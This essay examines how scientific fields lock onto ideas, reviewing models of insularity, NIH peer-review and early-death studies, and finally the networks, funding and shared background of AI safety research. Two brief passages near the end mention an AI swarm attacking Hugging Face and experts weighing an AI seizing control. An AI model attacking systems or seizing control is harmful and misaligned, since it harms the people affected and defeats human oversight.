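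Separate groups can protect a minority hypothesis from both dangers, because they don't all respond to the same unlucky result and they can hire for themselves. Suppose that 15 of a field's 100 senior scientists hold the better hypothesis. With the numbers used above, their hypothesis will die out if candidates face judges drawn from the whole field, because 15 per cent is below the threshold of 22 per cent. If the 15 work in a cluster of departments with only 20 senior posts and hire their own students, they make up 75 per cent of the judges there, and their hypothesis will flourish locally. Akerlof and Michaillat don't model separate departments, but this follows from applying their rule to each part of the field. Separate hiring may be one reason drift survived among Swiss and Dutch geologists, whose appointments did not depend on Americans.

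Closure can help or harm depending on who practises it. A small group may keep an unpopular idea alive by hiring people who share it, but a majority that hires people who share its own view may bury that idea. Selective hiring can protect a small group's false idea just as well as a true one, and believers in cold fusion could use it too. Separation is therefore useful only if the groups eventually have to face each other's evidence.

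Separating scientists also delays agreement. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that keeping scientists working on different theories can do harm when it stops a community from agreeing quickly on a successful one. In medicine, that delay harms patients. Separation isn't the only way to preserve variety. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists sparse networks alongside other mechanisms, such as errors in passing on information and people's reluctance to change their habits. A funder worried about early agreement could pay a few groups to keep testing the rival hypothesis and let everybody read all the results. That would avoid the worst problems of both models, provided the people in those groups could still find permanent jobs.

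### What such models can establish

Models of this kind can refute claims that something is impossible by providing counterexamples that anyone can check. They show that sharing more data doesn't always make scientists more likely to find the truth as a group, and that a true hypothesis doesn't always win eventually when both sides are equally biased. They also show that lock-in doesn't require misconduct. The simulated researchers in Zollman's model respond correctly to the evidence they see, and in the other model a modest preference for like-minded colleagues is enough to produce lock-in.

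It is much less clear whether these models explain anything that has happened. In *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, Šešelja (2022) argues that simple, untested models of scientists show how something could happen but leave it unclear under what conditions it would. She thinks researchers can narrow down those conditions by testing families of related models, as Zollman's critics have begun to do. *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* goes further, arguing that the results of such simulations are uninformative about actual science unless they survive tests of this sort. Rosenstock and colleagues take a middle position. They think the models point to effects worth looking for, especially effects that appear under many different assumptions.

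By that standard, the benefit of reducing communication is not well supported, because it disappears under so many conditions. The value of temporary disagreement has better support, since it appeared in all the network models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss. Akerlof and Michaillat's result held in the variations they tried, none of which let established scientists change their minds.

Neither model can show how often fields lock onto a false hypothesis, or that insularity caused any particular case. The numbers that determine the result, such as the 20 per cent bias in the example above, are assumptions. To apply the models to a real field, researchers would have to measure who hears whose results, and how much more harshly reviewers judge work of equal quality when they disagree with its hypothesis.

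## Gatekeepers, grants and careers measured across many fields

Planck remarked that a new truth wins when its opponents die. Economists can test this by comparing the research topics of eminent scientists who die in mid-career with those of similar scientists who live on. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin followed the topics of 452 life scientists who died early. If established figures keep outsiders away from their topics, outsiders should arrive after those figures die.

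### Research topics that lost their star

The 452 scientists came from a list of 12,935 leading scientists in American biomedicine, about 5 per cent of the workforce. Those on the list had won large grants or major prizes, drawn many citations, registered many patents or joined a national academy. All 452 died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while they were still publishing or holding grants. About four in ten died suddenly. On average, the 452 had published 138 papers and received $16.6 million from NIH.

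Azoulay and his colleagues wanted to study collaboration and citation, among other things, so they needed to define fields without using either. They took each article from the last five years of a star's life on which the star was the last author, the position biologists reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each article, they used a PubMed function that finds related articles by comparing titles, abstracts and subject keywords. For a 1998 paper on yeast from Ira Herskowitz's laboratory, it returned 72 related articles. Each set counted as one subfield, and the 452 stars had 3,076 of them. These subfields are much smaller than the fields in the historical cases, with an average of about 76 articles by the time the star died.

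For comparison, they found articles in the same journal and year by stars who were still alive, who were of similar age and whose articles had similar numbers of authors and citations. This gave them 31,142 control subfields, which had developed in much the same way until the death. The logic of the comparison is

$$\text{effect}=\frac{A_1/A_0}{B_1/B_0}-1$$

where $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the yearly numbers of papers before and after the death in subfields that lost a star, and $B_0$ and $B_1$ are the same numbers for the controls. The full estimates also adjust for the calendar year and the subfield's age.

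In this design, an increase is measured relative to the controls, so it can occur even when a subfield shrinks. Work on a narrow topic usually peaks and then declines, and in both groups the peak came about two years before the death. Suppose the controls then fall from 100 papers to 80, and the subfields that lost a star fall from 100 to 87. The effect is 87/80 − 1, or an increase of about 9 per cent.

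After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the controls, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. The 8.6 per cent figure also appears in the working paper that Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin released in 2015 and revised in 2018. Total output rose by 5.2 per cent, but the margin of error includes no change. Grants fell by 23 per cent for collaborators and rose by 12 per cent for others.

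The effect on non-collaborators is statistically clear but small in absolute terms. They published about 3.3 papers a year in an average subfield, so an increase of 8.6 per cent is roughly one extra paper every three or four years. The difference kept growing in the years after the death.

The extra papers came mostly from outsiders. The star's competitors within the subfield did not take over. The newcomers had published little or nothing there before, though most were established scientists from other areas, not beginners. Their papers were also unusually successful:

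| How often other scientists cited the paper, compared with others of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 per cent | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. Citations measure attention rather than truth, but this pattern is hard to explain if the newcomers were only filling a gap with routine work.

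They worked on the subfield's central questions and drew on newer research and on research from outside the subfield. Their work did not usually overturn what the star had believed. Azoulay and colleagues measured whether later papers that cite a new article stop citing the work it built on, which one would expect after an upheaval, and found no radical disruption. The study therefore shows that a dominant person can keep new approaches out of a topic, but not that any of these subfields had locked onto a false hypothesis.

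### Why outsiders had stayed away

The results don't seem to come from the stars turning down their rivals' grants and papers. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH grant panel and only three had edited a journal. Dropping those few from the data hardly changed the results.

Azoulay and his colleagues looked for other explanations by splitting the subfields in half on various characteristics and estimating the increase in outside papers for each half. The last six comparisons below include only subfields whose stars had above-average citations, because those subfields attracted most of the newcomers.

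| Characteristic of the star or subfield | Increase when it is low | Increase when it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | 4% | 13% |
| Star's NIH funding | 1% | 18% |
| How close the subfield's articles are in topic | 22% | 7% |
| How much its articles cite one another | 17% | 10% |
| How cliquish its co-authors are | 14% | 7% |
| Editorials written by the star's collaborators | 16% | 9% |
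| Collaborators on NIH grant panels | 14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

The increase was larger after the death of a more eminent star, which suggests to the researchers that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge someone so prominent. If so, a star could deter outsiders without doing anything to exclude them.

The measure of cliquishness is the clustering coefficient. Take every case in which one scientist has written papers with two others. The coefficient is the share of those cases in which the two others have also written with each other:

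$$C=\frac{\text{pairs of a scientist's co-authors who have also written together}}{\text{all pairs of a scientist's co-authors}}$$

with the pairs added up over all the scientists in the subfield. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Carla have all written with one another, and Dan only with Ann. Ann's co-authors make three pairs, of which one (Ben and Carla) has written together. Ben's co-authors make one pair and so do Carla's, and both pairs have written together. So $C$ is 3/5, or 0.6.

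The clustering coefficient measures a different aspect of cohesion from density. If twenty researchers form two groups of ten, and each has written with everyone in their own group but nobody in the other, the density is only 0.47 but the clustering coefficient is 1. The coefficient is an imperfect sign of insularity, because a paper with five authors links all five to one another. A field can therefore score high just because its experiments need big teams.

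Outside papers increased about twice as much in subfields with less clustering as in those with more. The differences for the other two measures of coherence, topic and citation, were in the same direction, as one would expect if cohesion leads to closure, but none of the three was statistically significant at the usual level. The result for grant panels looks more dramatic, since outside papers seem not to have increased at all where the star's collaborators were judging grants. However, that estimate is based on fewer than a tenth of the subfields, and the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 23 per cent to a rise of 11 per cent.

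These comparisons show only correlations, as Azoulay and colleagues state. A cliquish subfield may also be older, more technical or nearly exhausted, and any of these could discourage newcomers. The average effect of a star's death is fairly secure, because whether a star dies early is close to random.

Scientists from other areas may be reluctant to challenge a star because the star is likely to solve the problem first. In that case, staying away is a sensible division of labour, and the field loses little.

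Competition for grants may also contribute. NIH panels rank each application against others that the same panel has judged, so a star who regularly wins grants pushes rivals down the list. When the star dies, someone else gets the grant. This would explain why the increase was so much larger for the best-funded stars, even if nobody had deferred to them. The data can't separate this effect from deterrence.

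The ages of the stars who died are a further reason for caution about Planck's version of events. Most of the effect came from stars who died younger, and for the older ones it was small and uncertain. If old scientists were blocking new ideas, the deaths of the oldest stars should have made the most difference. Perhaps scientists near retirement no longer deter anyone.

The newcomers did not publish more in total either. Their extra papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. Whether this shift after the stars' deaths was a gain depends on the value of the work they gave up, which nobody has measured. The working paper's abstract concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". The published article drops that conclusion from its abstract and calls the implications for social welfare ambiguous. A star who guards a young topic might, for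 example, help researchers working on it build on shared methods, as Delbrück's treaty did for the phage group.

### Reviewers who know the applicant's work

Even if stars rarely sit on grant panels, ordinary specialists do, and they may favour work like their own. Li (2017) studied this at NIH in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*. Such bias is hard to identify because a specialist who supports an application from her own area may instead be recognising good work that others miss.

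A small model separates the two. Let $U$ be the quality an application needs to deserve funding. A reviewer judging work outside her area recommends it if she expects its quality to exceed $U$. For work in her own area she gets an additional personal benefit $B$ from seeing it succeed, so she recommends it if

$$E(\text{quality})>U-B$$

but she can also judge its quality more accurately. If $U$ is 70 and $B$ is 5, she will support related work that she thinks merits only 66. Bias of this kind helps every related application. Expertise helps the good ones and hurts the bad ones, because she is harder to fool. So if specialists are only biased, related applications should do better whatever their quality, and if they are only better informed, quality should count for more among related applications.

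In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), a draft of the article, Li tested this with almost 100,000 applications. She treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Simply counting citations would mislead, because well-cited applicants probably write better applications. But NIH panels had permanent members, who served for four years, and temporary members, who filled in. Both groups had similar records as scientists, but the permanent members had more influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent reviewers.

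She also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for these grants usually submit work that is nearly finished, and many publish it even if they get no money. She matched application titles to papers published too soon after the decision for the grant to have affected them, and counted those papers' citations.

In the draft, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, which would take a 20 per cent chance to about 20.6. Improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation would have had the same effect. But panels were more than 50 per cent better at telling good applications from bad ones when at least one permanent member worked in the area. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), excluding closely linked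 reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3 per cent. The published abstract gives the more guarded conclusion that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

This is good evidence against keeping insiders off panels. It is less reassuring about lock-in, because Li measured quality by citations, which come largely from the same field as the reviewers. If most of a field thinks a virus can't cause Alzheimer's disease, its members will reject a proposal to study the virus and then ignore any resulting paper, so by Li's measure the rejection would be correct. Her method can show that a panel disagrees with its field, but not that the whole field is wrong.

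The Association also reports Li's worry that a clubby field may deter students from applying. Studies of applications cannot detect people who never applied, though the newcomers in Azoulay's study may have stayed away for this reason while the star was alive.

### Reviewers who can't see the applicant's name

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues helped run the grant competition they studied, which gave them unusual control. An American medical school invited short proposals for research on hormone-related disease and received 150. The 12 best would each win $2,500 and a better chance in a second round worth $1 million. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists as judges, some who worked on the disease and some who did not, and randomly assigned each judge 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10. Judges did not know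 who had written the proposals or who else was judging.

To measure how far a judge's expertise was from a proposal, they used the keywords that librarians assign to medical papers. If $p_k$ is 1 when keyword $k$ applies to the proposal and 0 when it doesn't, and $e_k$ is the number of the judge's own papers with that keyword, then the similarity of the two is

$$\frac{\sum_k p_k e_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k e_k^2}}$$

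which is 0 when they share no keywords and approaches 1 as the judge's work concentrates on the proposal's topics. They then ranked all the pairs from closest to most distant.

Judges gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. Going from the closest pairing of judge and proposal to the most distant raised the score by 1.1 points, or 0.9 with the strictest controls. Judges were assigned to proposals at random, so distance itself must have caused the difference. The difference was large enough to matter, since ranking the proposals by the closest experts' scores alone moved each one by 32 places on average.

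They also measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 33 are new, its novelty is one half. Judges rewarded novelty up to a point and penalized only the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight-line estimate puts the most novel proposals well below the least novel, by about 2.7 points, though the relationship was not really linear.

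The novelty result is weaker evidence than the distance result. Nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random, so the researchers had to adjust for the author's record and the proposal's topic, length and format. They had that information for only 689 of the 2,130 pairings. They also concede that very novel proposals may be worse on average, in which case the judges were right to mark them down.

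If insiders were protecting their territory, they should have been harshest towards proposals that were both highly novel and close to their own work, since those threaten them most. Boudreau and colleagues found no such pattern, and senior judges behaved like junior ones. They think experts see more of the flaws in work they know well, and that everyone misjudges ideas that don't fit what they already know. If that's right, a field can be closed to new ideas even when its gatekeepers have nothing to lose, and bringing in judges from other specialities would not solve the problem.

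A small penalty for novelty can shut out a lot of work when money is scarce. NIH funds fewer than one application in six. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, the top sixth win, and judges mark novel proposals half a standard deviation below equally good conventional ones. The novel proposals' chance of success falls from 17 per cent to about 7. Rejection can also end work on an idea. Boudreau and his colleagues cite research showing that scientists drop between a third and a half of the projects that fail to win a grant, along with the lines of research behind them.

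The two studies of peer review seem to disagree, since NIH reviewers favoured work related to their own and the medical school's judges marked it down. Differences in setting might explain this. NIH panels knew the applicants' names, discussed the applications together and were dividing up their own fields' money. The medical school's judges worked alone on anonymous proposals. Reviewers may favour people they know while judging familiar ideas harshly, but neither study tested this directly. If so, hiding names would reduce favouritism but not the penalty for novelty.

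### Paying scientists to move, and fields too large or too centralised

Funders can try to offset these habits by paying for neglected topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH calls for research on specified subjects to estimate how much money it takes to draw scientists away from their current work, and found that even a small change of topic takes a substantial amount. This fits the account of path dependence, in which training and equipment tie people to their subject. It also means a field can ignore a rival hypothesis for a long time without hostility, because nobody offers enough money to make switching worthwhile. Myers also found that the calls tended to attract more productive scientists, which may offset the extra cost.

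Cohesive communities may also produce less reliable results. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, collected about 51,000 published claims that a particular drug or chemical changes the activity of a particular gene, and checked them against a large set of automated experiments. Claims that appeared in several papers held up better than claims from a single paper. But among claims with more than one published finding, those from centralised communities, where the same authors appear on many papers and use similar methods, held up less well than those from communities of independent teams.

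This comes close to directly testing Duede and Evans's argument that agreement among people who share methods is weaker evidence. The researchers could not assign scientists to communities at random, so difficult topics might have produced both the centralised communities and the unreliable results. A false claim about one gene is also much smaller than a false hypothesis that organises a field.

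A field's size may also slow its progress. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined about 90 million papers across 241 subjects. When a subject published more papers in a year, citations went more heavily to papers that were already famous, the list of most-cited papers changed less, and new papers were less likely to displace older work. Chu and Evans suggest that readers faced with too many papers fall back on the well-known ones. These findings are also correlations, and they again use citations as a proxy for progress. But if the explanation is right, a field can become fixed on its established ideas even if it is open to newcomers.

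### Weighing closure, money and incentives

Closure has the firmest support of the three causes, because studies that use early deaths or random assignment come closer to real experiments than the historical cases do. But the measured effects are modest, and deliberate gatekeeping explains little of them. Outsiders mostly seem to have stayed out without anyone blocking them, and even judges with no apparent stake in the outcome marked down very unfamiliar ideas.

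Comparing the favouritism Li found with Akerlof and Michaillat's model of biased promotion suggests that the everyday bias of reviewers is not enough to lock in a field that has good tests. If a bias of only 3 per cent applied to jobs, a false hypothesis could persist in the model only where holding the better one improved a candidate's chances by less than about 3 percentage points, so tests would have to be almost useless. The comparison is rough, because favouring work close to one's own is different from favouring a hypothesis, and a star's former student may meet several friendly panels over a career.

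Money probably matters at least as much as a field's closure to outsiders. It takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topics, and many abandon a project when a panel rejects it. After a star scientist's death, outsiders won more grants and published more papers. But only Myers studied the effect of money by itself. The other studies don't separate it from the judgement of the people who award the money, so we don't know how much a funder could achieve without changing the reviewers.

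Career incentives have the least direct evidence, although they may explain much of the rest, since an outsider who avoids a star's topic is making a career decision. The people who moved in after a star's death were mostly established, as one would expect if the risk were too great for beginners, but Azoulay and his colleagues didn't test whether job security was the reason. The testimony of Alzheimer's researchers who changed subject after a hostile review is more specific than anything in these data.

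Apart from Chu and Evans, these studies all concern modern biomedicine, and most concern the NIH, so they are a better guide to Alzheimer's research than to American geology in the 1920s. They also describe the average subfield or application, but lock-in may be rare and concentrated in a few fields where several of these effects coincide. None of the studies recorded which hypothesis the scientists held. To measure whether reviewers favor the dominant hypothesis, someone would have to give them the same proposal in two versions, one based on that hypothesis and one on its rival.

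## How insular AI safety research is

Nobody has tested AI safety research the way economists tested NIH grant panels. The evidence consists of coauthorship maps, interviews, and descriptions of the field's institutions. Most of it concerns how cohesive the field is rather than how closed it is to outsiders.

The field's boundary is also unclear. On the simplest account, AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) points out that this conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. Where the boundary lies affects how to interpret any gap between AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring community that studies harms AI systems already cause, such as reproducing social bias. Such a gap could be an ordinary division within one field or a sign that one field ignores another.

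### Safety and ethics researchers who write together

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the gap between the two fields. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant.

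Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, and as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list. Fewer than 10 per cent of papers were mixed. They scored authors in the same way, from their papers, then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of the links among the remaining 4,564 authors, 83.1 per cent joined two people on the same side.

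That figure doesn't show how many people work on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller counted 51 per cent of these authors as mixed, meaning they had published on both. Their percentages for safety, for ethics and for the whole network are consistent only if every tie joins two people labelled safety or ethics, so they must have either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each one to a side. Dropping the mixed authors would leave no ties between the two sides, because a paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have to be only about safety and also only about ethics. They probably assigned them, in which case many of the "insular" collaborations involve people who have published on both subjects.

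Whether 83 per cent is high depends on what one compares it with. Let $c$ be the share of ties that cross the divide, and let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of all tie ends that belong to each side. If people chose co-authors without regard to subject, a share $2pq$ of ties would cross. The published percentages imply that $c$ is about 0.17, $p$ about 0.55 and $q$ about 0.45, so

$$R=\frac{c}{2pq}=\frac{0.17}{2\times0.55\times0.45}\approx0.34$$

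Collaboration across the divide is about a third as common as it would be under random mixing. Roytburg and Miller's tests show that a gap this large is not due to chance. But researchers don't choose co-authors at random, so the same tests would find a gap between any two specialities.

A better baseline would be $R$ for other pairs of subfields at the same conferences, such as privacy and fairness, matched for size and vocabulary overlap. The divide between safety and ethics would be ordinary if those pairs typically scored about 0.3, but unusual if they scored 0.7. Roytburg and Miller did not compare any other pairs.

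Their labels also exaggerate the separation, because a safety paper written by two people both links them and moves each one's label towards "safety". One could avoid this by labelling researchers by their papers up to 2022 and counting only later collaborations. Roytburg and Miller have released their code and data, so somebody could run both checks with fairly little work.

The claim that the two communities depend on a few fragile links is weaker. According to the abstract, 5 per cent of papers carry more than 85 per cent of the connections between them. In the detailed results, the figure is for authors, and the best-connected 5 per cent lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was still 86.4 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, so a few prolific people would carry most of the paths between almost any two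 groups in this network. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled.

### The network of 200 papers

In *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of social science PhD students mapped a much smaller set of papers, 200 from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students chose the papers by hand and checked their choices against reading lists from a Berkeley research centre, a Harvard course, a textbook and LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish.

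Over 95 per cent of the authors belong to one connected component, so a chain of co-authors links any two of them. This is weak evidence that the community is densely connected, though the students took it as a sign of that. A network of 1,815 people needs only 1,814 ties to be connected, about 0.1 per cent of the possible pairs. A single paper with 50 authors supplies 1,225 ties.

Their findings about which people connect the others are more useful. People with more than one affiliation made up less than 10 per cent of all authors, but over 60 per cent of the top quarter ranked by how often they lay on the shortest paths between others. Most of them had changed sector in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but ranked well below elite universities on a measure of links to other well-connected institutions. The companies therefore seem more insular than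 the universities.

The students doubted their own data and published the maps partly to ask for corrections. One reader pointed out that MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers. The students conceded that universities might look too central because people on such programmes may list their university as their affiliation. A list of papers that insiders regard as essential is also likely to leave out isolated researchers, which would make the field look more connected than it is. Nobody can tell whether AI safety is unusual without a comparison field, and the students plan to add one, perhaps another area of computer science.

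### Forums, career advice and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, describe four practices that reinforce one another and hold the AI safety community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. In their hypothetical example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the forums. By then, the same community has shaped what she worries about, where she works and what she reads.

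Ahmed and her colleagues don't examine other communities, so their account can't show that these practices create stronger ties than a medical school or a church does. The phage group also recruited through its own summer course, and the course kept the group open. The entry requirements of the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, are better evidence of closure. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, newcomers have to earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

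Some insiders share the concern. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in 2024, reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Eight said the field was too insular when asked about its mistakes. They complained that it dismissed AI ethics, avoided academic journals, ignored the social sciences and used off-putting jargon. Four thought too many people deferred to a few leading thinkers.

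The other nine did not necessarily disagree, since the interviewer did not ask everyone about insularity. But asking about mistakes invites criticism, and nobody in the sample was from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early safety organisation that several of the experts criticised. The interviews are also a few years old, and the field has grown quickly since. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, so newcomers are arriving, although many learn the subject from people already in it.

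Insiders have given several replies. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that vetting a stranger takes far more work than hiring someone he knows. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take three months, which is like three years elsewhere. Others, responding directly to the interviews, said that terms such as "x-risk" name useful ideas, and that some ethics researchers had been unwilling to cooperate when safety researchers approached them. One said the field's habits arose partly because established science had ignored it for two decades.

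That last reply is somewhat persuasive. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe". During those years, mainstream machine learning may have been the closed field, and the idea it neglected was that advanced AI could be dangerous. This explains why safety researchers built their own forums, but it is a weaker reason for relying on them now that universities are interested. Krueger has also reported that one reason colleagues gave him for not publishing in ordinary venues was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

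### Who pays

Philanthropic funding is the easiest to count. Manifund, which makes grants itself, lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026 in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Many of the figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to each other.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
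| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |
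| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is growing fast, but other funders are growing faster. A narrower count in its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, covering technical safety, security and training, puts its spending at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to spend more than $1 billion on this work in 2026.

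Economists often express concentration as the number of equal-sized funders that would produce it:

$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is each funder's share of the total. On Manifund's figures, $N$ rises from about 1.8 in 2025 to about 3 in 2026. The second figure is uncertain, partly because the OpenAI Foundation has not published a list of its AI safety grants.

Counting organisations also understates how much of the funding depends on a few people. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given to all causes, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and contributing to Lightcone Commons. Coefficient has asked for more donors, acknowledging in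 its post *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that the couple's foundation is not well placed to support some areas and organisations.

A grantee that appears to have many backers can still depend on one of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters behind the organisation's 2025 commitments. But a grant record copied by the Longterm Wiki (2026) shows $28.7 million over three years from Coefficient. If the total includes that grant, the other supporters provided a small part of it.

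Some funders' rules make it harder for one hostile reviewer to block an unusual project, the way one blocked Ruth Itzhaki's virus proposal. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about 40 people each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Such rules protect variety less if the people deciding think alike. Lightcone's fifteen evaluators, for example, include several of LessWrong's best-known writers.

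Governments give much less through open grants. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, and part of that money came from companies. Claire Cummings reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (2026) that OpenAI committed about £5.6 million to the project and that Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic also back it. In the United States, two government research agencies are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on AI interpretability and control.

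Companies also give directly. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years. But the largest AI companies spend most of their safety money on their own staff. Nobody seems to have published a total, so the companies' share of the field's funding is unknown.

### What company employment does to research

AI companies offer safety researchers an alternative to Coefficient's funding, along with computing power and access to unreleased models. They also gain some control over the results. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned how the work would look. He said this affected which projects people began, because nobody wants to spend months on something they may not be allowed to publish. A former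 OpenAI researcher said claims about how good AI would become were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

These are anonymous accounts from one company, and Transformer's main funder is Coefficient, which is itself part of this story. The incentive they describe is still plausible, because employees often own shares whose value depends on the company's success, and some can't speak freely even after they leave. Publication records wouldn't include projects that nobody started.

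An additional funder may not bring a different view, as the drug companies' choice of amyloid suggests. In AI safety, people move between companies, non-profits and funders. METR, which tests advanced AI models, has staff from leading AI companies and from Coefficient and Longview. This movement spreads knowledge, but it also means that these organisations' views may not be independent.

Philanthropy may soon depend more on the companies too. Smith reports an estimate that planned share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets, much of it held by people who made their money building AI. Some funders are trying to limit conflicts of interest. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient says that by default it will donate any shares it holds in AI companies to a malaria charity.

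### Whether a shared background produces shared mistakes

Critics inside and outside the field argue that people who learned AI safety from the same few writers will tend to be wrong about the same things. The usual examples are Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. The argument has a simple statistical form. Suppose that $n$ researchers estimate something, such as how likely a safety method is to fail, and that their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging their estimates is then only as good as averaging those of

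$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent researchers. With 100 researchers and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to fewer than five. Hiring another hundred with the same background would hardly help, because the number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is five. One competent person whose errors are unrelated to theirs would add more.

The formula is sound, but nobody has measured $\rho$ for AI safety researchers. The interviews suggest it is lower than the field's reputation implies. Seven experts expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's language models, and four did not. Seven gave some credence to the standard story of an AI that seizes control, and two rejected it. The interviewer had expected less disagreement. Some senior researchers came to the subject before reading Bostrom, or accept only parts of his argument. But everyone interviewed was at least somewhat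 persuaded that AI could threaten humanity's future, and people who disagree about details can still share an assumption that none of them notices.

The field may have made a few mistakes. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI risk, argued that classic warnings about a sudden leap in AI ability conflated a leap to human level with a leap beyond it. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the movement honours researchers over people who build organisations because of its academic roots. Nine of the 17 experts thought the field had relied too heavily on theoretical arguments. Evan Hubinger, one of the experts, replied that researchers had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, which is a good defence of much of the early work. But strong Go-playing programs were available by 2017, and researchers could have looked for hidden flaws in them years before FAR.AI did.

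Even if all of these were mistakes, that would not show that shared background caused them. Showing that would require evidence that people trained elsewhere avoided the same mistakes, and nobody has checked. Garfinkel was also working on the same problem, so the field's background did not prevent his criticism.

People who share a background can still be right. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that its early bets on AI safety had "aged really well". After a swarm of AI agents attacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research, which Coefficient had helped to start, to help analyse the attack. Berger is judging his own organisation, but he has a point that AI safety was worth working on. Being right that AI could be dangerous doesn't show that the field divided its work well among the possible dangers.

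### Studies that could detect neglect

Co-authorship maps and funding tables show who works with whom and who funds the work, but they can't show that the field wrongly ignored a question, let alone that insularity was the reason.

To find questions the field may have neglected, researchers could collect ones that people inside and outside it proposed in, say, 2020. A panel of insiders and outsiders, shown only the evidence available then, would judge how much work each question deserved. Questions that received much less attention in later papers and grants than the panel thought they deserved would be candidates for neglect. The panelists would know a good deal about what happened after 2020, so hindsight could somewhat bias their judgments.

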